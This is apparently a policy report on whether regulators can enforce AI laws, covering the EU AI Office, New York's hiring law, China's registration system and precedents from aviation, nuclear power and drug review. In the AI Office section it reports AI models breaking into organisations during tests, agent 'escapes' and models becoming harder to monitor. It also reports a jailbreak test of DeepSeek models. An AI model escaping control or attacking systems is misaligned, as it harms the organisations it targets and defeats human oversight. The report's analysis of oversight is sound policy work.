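The US counterpart of AISI is CAISI, part of a standards agency in the Commerce Department. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 to establish its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, while Britain started AISI with the equivalent of about $135 million. The sums cover different periods, so the real gap is less than thirteenfold, but it is still large given that most of the leading developers are in the US. CAISI does technical research as well as testing, and in March 2026 it published a study of the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release. Like AISI, it depends on the companies' cooperation.

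In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho identified 45 things that two executive orders and one act of Congress required the US government to do on AI. They searched public records for evidence that it had done each one, and could confirm this for fewer than 40%. Nearly half of the agencies they examined, including some that demonstrably used AI, had not published a required list of the ways they used it.

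The study counted only work the public could verify, so agencies may have done more without announcing it. The requirements mostly concerned the government's own plans and use of AI, which are easier to manage than a company that resists supervision. The result is therefore more worrying for regulation, because an agency that can't list the software it uses will struggle to inspect a company's software.

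Later audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, suggest gradual improvement. In December 2023 the GAO found that most large agencies had listed their AI uses, though many entries were incomplete or wrong, and it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. In September 2024 it found that agencies had completed all 13 of the management and staffing tasks it reviewed from President Biden's executive order on AI. Those tasks had been due by the end of March.

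Some of those 13 tasks were fairly simple, such as setting up a group to coordinate hiring, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the tasks came with short deadlines and close attention from the White House, which suggests that the earlier failure was partly due to a lack of political interest rather than ability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Sharing and borrowing experts

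Governments that cannot hire enough specialists can share the ones they have. The European Commission wanted to move some supervision tasks from national authorities to the AI Office. It estimated that the AI Office would need 53 people for this work, 55% fewer than the 117 that national authorities would need between them. The Commission was arguing for its own expansion, so its estimate deserves some caution. But the reasoning is sound, because a developer sells much the same chatbot in every member state and 27 national teams would repeat each other's tests.

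British regulators cooperate more loosely through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which dates from 2020 and now links four of them. Its joint teams on subjects such as algorithms and encryption have helped the four share knowledge and develop common views. Yet nearly six years after the forum began, regulators were still telling Parliament that their approach was disconnected and short of money. Joint teams can keep agencies from duplicating work, but the agencies still have to pay the teams' members from their own budgets.

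The AI Office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can warn the office of risks, and its members can evaluate models for it. The panel first met around the time the office's enforcement powers began, so it has little track record. Its members have other jobs. If each gave ten days a year, the panel would supply 600 days of work, roughly as much as three full-time employees. It will probably be more useful for rare knowledge that the office needs only occasionally, such as how a particular pathogen behaves, than for routine supervision.

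Secondments, in which another employer lends someone for a year or two, give regulators current knowledge without creating a permanent post. US law already lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits. Staff lent by AI developers would have the most up-to-date knowledge but also the worst conflicts of interest, since they would return to a company that the agency oversees. Agencies can also borrow expertise from each other. The EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission's digital department, which includes the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered the cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. There is little evidence yet on whether such arrangements improve enforcement.

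AI tools might help a small staff do more. A language model could compare a company's safety report with its earlier published plan and list every promised test that the report omits. This would help most with the kind of reading in the first row of the workload table, which already needs the fewest people. Staff would still have to judge whether a missing test mattered and whether the tests in the report were any good.

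According to the survey that S&P Global cites, 2% of financial supervisors had deployed generative AI throughout their work, while 30% of financial institutions reported broad use. An AI regulator has a further difficulty because it supervises the companies that make the best AI tools. Unless the regulator ran a model on its own machines, it would have to send one developer's confidential documents to a model made by that developer or a competitor.

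## What has happened where complex AI rules took effect?

Results are better evidence of how well an agency enforces a rule than the size of its staff, which is only indirect evidence. New York City has regulated hiring algorithms since 2023, and the state's auditors concluded that it enforced the law badly. Most of the better-known AI laws are too new to judge by results. The table shows where the main ones stood in early December 2026.

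| Rule | Start of duties | Main enforcer | Can anyone judge its enforcement yet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring algorithms | July 2023 | City consumer department | Yes: it failed in the first two years |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | National authorities | Yes: large fines, but slow decisions |
| EU Digital Services Act, largest platforms | August 2023 | European Commission | Partly: few final decisions |
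| China's rules on generative AI services | August 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Partly: officials are active but publish few results |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025, with penalties from August 2026 | AI Office | No |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | State attorney general | No |
| New York State's RAISE Act | January 2027 | State attorney general | Not started |
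| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 and August 2028 | National authorities | Not started |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Never | State attorney general | The legislature replaced it before it took effect |

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote. Every year the employer must have an independent auditor test whether the software favours one sex or ethnic group, and must post a summary of the results online. It must also tell applicants that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

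The auditor's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women for an interview, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

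About five months after enforcement began, 155 students acting as job seekers looked for these audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that among 391 employers, they found 18 audits (about 5%) and 13 notices to applicants (about 3%).

The study could not show that any employer had broken the law, although the missing audits look like mass disobedience. Under the city's rules, the law covers a program only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. If two companies use the same program differently, the law may therefore require only one of them to have an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders cannot see how it decided. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that a missing audit does not show whether an employer broke the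 law. According to SHRM, an association of personnel managers, lawmakers had narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, because a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination under other laws. An employer that posts nothing risks at most $547,500 a year in penalties for one continuing violation ($1,500 × 365). A hypothetical 2% chance of paying the full amount would make the expected cost about $11,000, much less than a discrimination case can cost. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. Hiring software may mostly be fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have kept them private.

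The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

No court has ruled on those 17, and one company may account for several of them. But the comparison probably makes the city look better than it should. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had published an audit. These companies had therefore at least tried to comply, and the reviewers had documents to check. The sample excluded companies that had posted nothing.

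The complaints system worked no better. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring software never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. The department received very few complaints and told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a hotline that failed to pass on complaints would also keep the number low.

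A lack of expertise explains little of this, because the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had specialists who could have helped, and the department did not consult them on possible violations. The department also did not use its own enforcement workbook. It said it waited for complaints because its resources were limited. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power and rarely used it.

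The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It will consult the city's specialists and ask some employers to demonstrate their software. It refused to set up a process for finding breaches without a complaint, and it would not commit to a full investigation of the 17 potential problems. Better reviews will therefore help mainly with employers that have already published something. To reach the others, the city would need to know who uses the software, for example by keeping a register of all employers that use it, however much weight they give the score.

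### The EU's powers over AI models

The AI Act gives the European Commission much stronger powers over developers than New York City has over employers. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has had to keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission could ask for cooperation during the first year, but could compel it only from 2 August 2026. Christoph describes the powers as a series of increasingly strong steps that the Commission can take if a company does not comply.

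| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | It must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, or appoint experts to test it, with access to source code if necessary | The documents were insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Tell a company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | To demand risk reduction, it needs serious and substantiated concern from an evaluation |
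| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | It must find that the company acted intentionally or negligently |

Because of the condition on Article 93, the Commission will struggle to justify an order to make a model safer if its own staff cannot run a convincing evaluation. Alternatively, a company can offer commitments, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case, as it often does in competition law.

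Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for withholding information or access. In the act as adopted in 2024, that limit applies to misleading national authorities, under a different article. Article 101 sets the 3% maximum for withholding information or access too, so a company could be fined as much for refusing to cooperate as for the breach it was hiding.

### The AI Office's first four months

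The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers in the EU. Borak (2026) reported two days later, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received the requests.

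Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides the requests into two sets. One set went to over 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the office. An official can check a website for the summary. A missing summary does not always prove a breach, because companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025. But release dates are usually public, so the office can determine whether a company has breached the rule far more easily than New York City can.

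The office sent the other set, on safety, to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they secure their models, whether outside experts evaluate them, and how they monitor them after release. The answers to these questions are harder to check. The requests Mätzler describes were "simple" requests. For AI systems such as chatbots, according to Mondaq, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if its reply is misleading, and the Commission can follow up with a more formal demand. For models, the 2024 text of Article 101 allows a fine for any failure to comply with an Article 91 request, so a developer that ignored one would risk a fine.

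By then the AI Office had its first hard case, the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models broke into three organisations during tests. On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them before going public (Foo, 2026). That autumn the AI Office asked for more information. The companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) confirmed on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies.

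On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. She says in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also says that companies do not always know what their own agents are doing. If so, a demand for documents can reveal only part of what happened, because nobody recorded the rest. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the office also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

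In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The article relied on unnamed sources, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

#### Does the act cover a test that goes wrong?

The main legal obstacle is that the act excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the act's lead negotiators, argued that this leaves Europeans unprotected during tests. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, a Commission spokesman replied that the act applies from the testing phase if a company loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's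 internal market.

The Commission has a reasonable textual argument, because Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A company could answer that this duty begins only when it puts the model on the market, and that an internal version was still research. According to Bloomberg's sources, officials might treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would be easier to make if the model had already been on sale when the incident occurred. Until a court decides, the AI Office will not know whether its powers cover the kind of incident that has so far caused the most alarm.

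US export controls are a second obstacle. Before August the Commission depended on developers to offer access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI did so while Anthropic was slower with Mythos, and that a spokesperson promised the new powers would secure access if necessary. The EU eventually tested Mythos, but US export control orders delayed this by months, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. The Commission cannot lift a US government order that forbids an American company to provide access, even though it can fine the company for refusing.

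On this record, the AI Office has been fairly quick. It first requested information from companies 22 days after gaining the power to do so, and asked again when the answers were inadequate. It has not yet publicly used Article 92 to evaluate a model, ordered a company to change anything or imposed a fine. A Commission spokesman told AFP that the act had already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details. The most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, Uuk reports, so three research and advocacy groups have asked EU leaders to give the office the capacity to verify what companies tell it.

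### How long European cases take

Older European laws give some idea of what may follow. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs how organisations use personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. National authorities enforce it. When a company operates across the EU, the authority in the country of its European headquarters takes the lead, under a system called the one-stop shop. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for Meta, Google, Apple and many others.

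One of the first GDPR complaints shows how the system can slow a case down. On 25 May 2018, the day the law took effect, the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that Facebook and Instagram were forcing users to accept personalised advertising. In 2021 Ireland's data protection commission, the lead authority, proposed to accept Meta's main legal argument and fine Facebook €28 million to €36 million, mostly for failing to explain its data processing clearly to users. Other national authorities objected, so the dispute went to the European Data Protection Board, which represents all of them. The board overruled the Irish commission, which fined Meta €390 million over the two services in January 2023, four years and seven months after the complaint.

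Collecting the money takes longer still. By the end of 2025 the Irish commission had imposed just over €4 billion in fines and had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Under Irish law a fine becomes payable only once a court has confirmed it, and the companies have appealed against most of the large ones. By the reasoning in Becker's model, a fine deters a company less if the company pays it years later.

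Some companies may never pay their fines. Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet, received fines totalling more than €90 million from the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch authorities. It has no office in the EU, maintains that the law does not apply to it, and has no obvious European assets to seize. The large AI developers earn too much in Europe to ignore fines this way, but a small foreign developer that publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download could.

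GDPR enforcement has also had quick successes. In August 2024 the Irish commission asked the High Court in Dublin to stop the social network X from training its Grok models on Europeans' public posts. X agreed to suspend the practice within days and later made that commitment permanent. The commission had the power to act urgently, was targeting a single practice that was easy to describe, and was willing to go to court, none of which was true in the case against Meta.

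The AI Act's designers put general-purpose models under the Commission partly to avoid the one-stop shop. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act (DSA) the closest precedent, because under that law the Commission itself supervises the largest online platforms. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

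The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings in December 2023, against X, and fined the company €120 million two years later, in less than half the time the Irish case took. The fine covered X's misleading blue "verified" badges, its inadequate public archive of advertisements, and its obstacles to researchers who wanted data. An official can demonstrate each of these by trying to use the service. The Commission left open the harder question of whether X did enough to limit illegal content and manipulation.

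A negotiated case can end much sooner. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, because TikTok had launched it without first assessing whether it was addictive. TikTok withdrew the rewards from the EU, and in August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made the withdrawal binding. Article 93 of the AI Act would let the Commission reach a similar agreement with an AI developer.

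If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did against X, it would reach a decision in about December 2028. By then OpenAI would probably have replaced the models involved several times. A fine could still make the company more careful with later models, but an order about a particular model's safeguards would come too late to matter. The Commission would have to use faster tools, such as commitments, before the case was complete.

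Central enforcement also concentrates political pressure on one institution. Weeks after the decision against X, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a separate law on digital competition, and President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has still kept opening cases. In January 2026 it began another DSA investigation of X after sexualised images of real people made by Grok appeared on the platform (Help Net Security, 2026, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*). But it may weigh each penalty against the risk of American tariffs, and outsiders cannot tell when it has held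 back.

### Why Europe postponed its high-risk rules

The AI Act's longest list of duties concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps run a power grid. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices.

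The official reason was that the technical standards were not ready. European product law usually states a general aim and leaves the details to CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies whose committees consist largely of industry experts. A company that follows their published standard can presume it has complied. Without a standard, a maker of hiring software has to decide what "appropriate" accuracy is, and an official has to decide whether to accept its answer. The Commission asked in 2023 for AI standards by April 2025, but the committees missed that deadline. They had to reach consensus among many countries on matters product engineers seldom deal with, such as discrimination.

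The act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when suitable standards are missing. But that would have required technical staff whom the AI Office was struggling to hire, and companies would probably have attacked the results as the work of bureaucrats. The Commission proposed a delay instead. At first it wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for stand-alone systems. The final law sets fixed dates, which are easier to plan around but apply even if the standards aren't ready.

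Many governments were not ready either. Every member state had to name its national authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list showed contact points for eight of the 27. That count is only a rough guide to readiness, because some countries may have had working authorities they had not yet reported to the Commission, and others may have named an office with no staff. The DSA had the same problem. In May 2025, more than a year after the deadline, the Commission took five countries to court because they had not appointed a national coordinator or had not given it the powers it needed.

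Missing standards were only part of the reason for the delay. European companies had lobbied against the cost of the rules, and the Commission presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut paperwork and make Europe more competitive. Because both motives favored delay, the postponement is weak evidence of how well national officials would have coped. It does show that the EU passed the law before anyone had worked out what compliance would look like.

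### Colorado, California and New York

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law on AI used in important decisions about jobs, housing, loans and other services. The law would have required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess each system's effects every year. In August 2025 legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it before it took effect. The new law, which begins in January 2027, is narrower. It mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and give them a way to contest the result.

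Companies defeated the demanding standard in Colorado's original act before the state began enforcing it, so the act's fate cannot show whether the attorney general's office could have enforced it. The companies had argued that "reasonable care" was too vague to plan for. The federal government also opposed the act. A December 2025 executive order singled out Colorado's law for criticism and directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

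California's SB 53 took effect on time. The attorney general can enforce safety plans and incident reporting, and can penalise false statements about catastrophic risk. No penalty under the act has become public. The wording of a company's plan or of the law was an obstacle in the two best candidates for a first case. OpenAI disputed what its plan required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and the act did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

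Eleven months without a penalty could mean that companies are complying, that the attorney general is investigating quietly, or that nobody is checking. Better information is due from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report to it.

The attorney general's office can move quickly on AI when the law is familiar. In January 2026, when Grok was producing sexualised images of real people, the office opened an investigation and within two days ordered Grok's maker, xAI, to stop. The order relied mainly on existing laws about sexual images and unfair business practices. Anyone with an account could see the evidence, while a breach of a safety plan may be visible only inside the company.

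New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely copies the duties in California's SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike SB 53, it requires large developers to register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator for banks and insurers. The department has long reviewed companies' own risk plans, but not plans about AI models.

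### China's registration system

China has run a complex AI regime for more than three years. Its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public. Providers must pass a security assessment and register before launching a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes almost any chatbot. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the system with its provincial offices. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and about 750 a year later.

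A provider starts by testing its own service. Official guidance from February 2024, which has since become a national standard, lists 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and harm to personal rights. The provider must do the following, among other things:

- sample its training data and drop any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful;
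- keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords;
- put at least 1,000 test questions to the model and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable;
- show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

The provider sends the results to the provincial office, along with access to the service, and officials then test it with their own questions. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials had tested models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba. An employee of one start-up told the newspaper that the start-up failed the first time without a clear explanation, had to ask other companies what the officials wanted, and passed on the second attempt after several months. Companies bear most of the burden, since they face delays, need staff to build keyword lists and test questions, and use filters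 that also block harmless answers.

The CAC examines hundreds of AI products before release, which many sceptics consider beyond a government's ability. But most of what it examines is easier to judge than catastrophic risk. Chinese officials have the final say on whether an answer is politically acceptable because they set the standard, but no official can settle in the same way whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

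The tests are also better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose a model gives a seriously dangerous answer once in every 10,000 replies. The chance that 1,000 test questions produce no such answer is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Questions aimed at the danger will reveal it more often, but testers have to know which questions to ask.

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested DeepSeek's models with a common trick for getting round safeguards. The most secure one complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and it tested downloaded copies without the filters that DeepSeek adds to its registered service. Even so, the result suggests that a developer can satisfy the CAC while the underlying model remains easy to misuse.

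Political backing explains part of China's capacity. The CAC enforces a priority of the country's leaders, and a company that challenges it in court is unlikely to win. The agency can therefore act on vague standards that an American or European judge might strike down. In June 2025 it announced that it had dealt with over 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI, some of which were operating without registration. If that count is right, evasion was common even under a regulator with few legal constraints.

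Outsiders cannot check the figure. The CAC publishes the name, provider and registration number of each approved service, but not the service's test results, the number of rejected applications or the reasons for rejection. These records do not show whether services still meet the standard after approval, or whether well-connected companies pass more easily. Foreign researchers can confirm that the political controls work by asking a Chinese chatbot about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, which it refuses to discuss, but they have no comparable way to find out how carefully anyone examined the other risks on the list.

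## How have regulators coped with other complex technologies?

AI laws are too new to show much about enforcement, but governments have supervised other complicated industries for decades. Aircraft makers, nuclear operators, drug companies and banks all know more about their work than the officials who oversee them. Regulators have tried different ways of closing that knowledge gap, with mixed results.

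### Aircraft makers that certify their own work

The US Federal Aviation Administration must certify every new airliner design before an airline can fly it. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because they know the product and the agency has limited staff. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) notes that US airlines operated more than ten million flights a year from 2010 to 2018 and had one passenger death in that whole period.

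The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt directly with an FAA official. In 2005 it created a programme under which it authorises a whole company to appoint and manage the engineers itself. Boeing had about 1,500 of these designees while the 737 MAX was being certified. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior, so there were more than 60 designees for each FAA engineer. Boeing's managers and advisers also screened what the designees passed on, which saved the FAA time but cut it off from people who had concerns.

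Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of two sensors on the fuselage, and in both crashes that sensor gave false readings.

When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it did not properly understand MCAS, part of the aircraft's flight control software. Boeing first designed MCAS as a fairly mild function for unusual high-speed turns, then adapted it to low speeds and made it much more powerful. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found that the safety assessments had not consistently kept up with these changes. It also found that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS left the agency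 unable to judge Boeing's work independently. The Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal auditor, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's MCAS assessments until after the first crash.

The designees had some of the missing information. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Several designees knew this and did not tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In 2013, a designee also approved a plan to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training.

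The FAA also delegated work it had first planned to do itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, including safety documents on MCAS. To delegate safely, an agency has to know which parts of a design are risky enough to check itself, but the FAA was making that choice about software it did not understand.

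Ignorance and thin staffing only partly explain the FAA's failures. According to the House Transportation Committee, senior FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on how to protect the MAX's rudder cables. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, but the foreign regulators and the auditor broadly agree with it about what the FAA failed to understand.

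Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this need not compromise safety if the agency stays closely enough involved. Later events support this finding. In 2019 the FAA took back the job of issuing the final certificate for each finished MAX, so its own staff were doing that work in 2023 when one left Boeing's factory without four bolts. A panel blew out of that aircraft in flight in January 2024. The National Transportation Safety Board's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* blames Boeing's training and oversight of its workers, and lists the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause.

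The FAA has since found a better way to decide how far to trust Boeing. From September 2025, the two issued the final certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) reported in July that inspections had found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it returned the whole job to Boeing. The comparison is inexpensive and fairly convincing, but it tests only whether Boeing builds aircraft to the approved design, so it could not have revealed the danger in the design of MCAS.

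Regulators find it harder to keep a company from influencing the retesting of its design. When Boeing sought approval to return the 737 MAX to service, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. A Senate Commerce Committee investigation found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

### Inspectors inside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations at least two of its own inspectors at every nuclear power site. These resident inspectors can walk into almost any part of the plant, read its logs, watch repairs and attend meetings. They normally have to leave a site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

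In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had roughly 2,800 employees for 94 operating reactors, or about 30 per reactor. Some of those employees work on waste, medical isotopes or new designs, so the number per reactor who work on operating reactors is lower. It is still far higher than the ratio at the EU AI Office's safety unit, which has fewer than two people for each company that has signed its code of practice.

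Inspectors on site did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of an American football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining about a centimetre thick still held in the coolant. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had suspected cracks in that part of the plant and had drafted an order to shut it down by the end of 2001. The owner objected, and the agency let the reactor run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had made this decision largely to limit the owner's financial losses, and that managers had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting.

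Britain relies more on safety cases, which each nuclear operator writes and specialists at the Office for Nuclear Regulation examine for weak points. This lets the regulator assess unfamiliar designs without writing detailed rules for each one, but it takes a lot of expert time. The office has roughly 700 staff for some 35 licensed sites, and its assessment of one French reactor design, the EPR, took about five years.

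The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and the officials who accepted the work did not notice.

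Critics say that this style of regulation has made nuclear power too expensive, and that people have died from the pollution from coal plants that reactors could have replaced. They point to the principle that operators must keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which sets no fixed level at which operators can stop reducing it. NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, says it spent over $500 million preparing its application to the NRC, which took more than three years to review it.

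Nuclear inspectors cost little compared with the revenue of the reactors they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission charges each operating reactor a flat fee of a little over $5 million a year, plus hourly charges. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, it earns about $315 million, so the flat fee is less than 2% of its revenue.

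Required design changes, and delays while companies make them, can cost much more. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) attributes over half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Regulation, poor management and unfinished designs all contributed to that rise. South Korea built reactors more cheaply over time by repeating similar designs, which suggests that strict safety review doesn't have to raise costs.

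### Fees that pay for medicine reviewers

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to prove to the FDA, usually with clinical trials, that the medicine is safe and effective. The agency's reviewers often reanalyse the patient data themselves instead of relying on the company's summary. By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and patients were waiting years for some useful drugs.

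Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies now pay a fee with each application ($4.3 million for a full one in the 2025 financial year), and the FDA spends the money on reviewers. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines. It keeps the fee whether or not it approves the drug. Congress must maintain its own funding, so the fees add to that funding instead of replacing it.

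A 2002 GAO audit found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The evidence on safety is less clear. The GAO also found that a larger share of drugs had been withdrawn for safety reasons since the act than before it, but the size of the difference depended on the years compared.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the plausible range runs from 1.3 to almost 28 times, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. Still, the finding is a reasonable warning to anyone who wants to give an AI regulator more money on condition that it meets deadlines.

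Faster approval also saves lives. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the act saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and that later left the market. On these figures, the fees were worthwhile even if rushed decisions did some harm.

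The fees have made the FDA dependent on the industry, since they now cover about two-thirds of its spending on human drugs. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its performance goals with drug companies. This affected how the agency could spend the money. For the first ten years, it could use the fees to review new drugs but not to monitor drugs already on sale.

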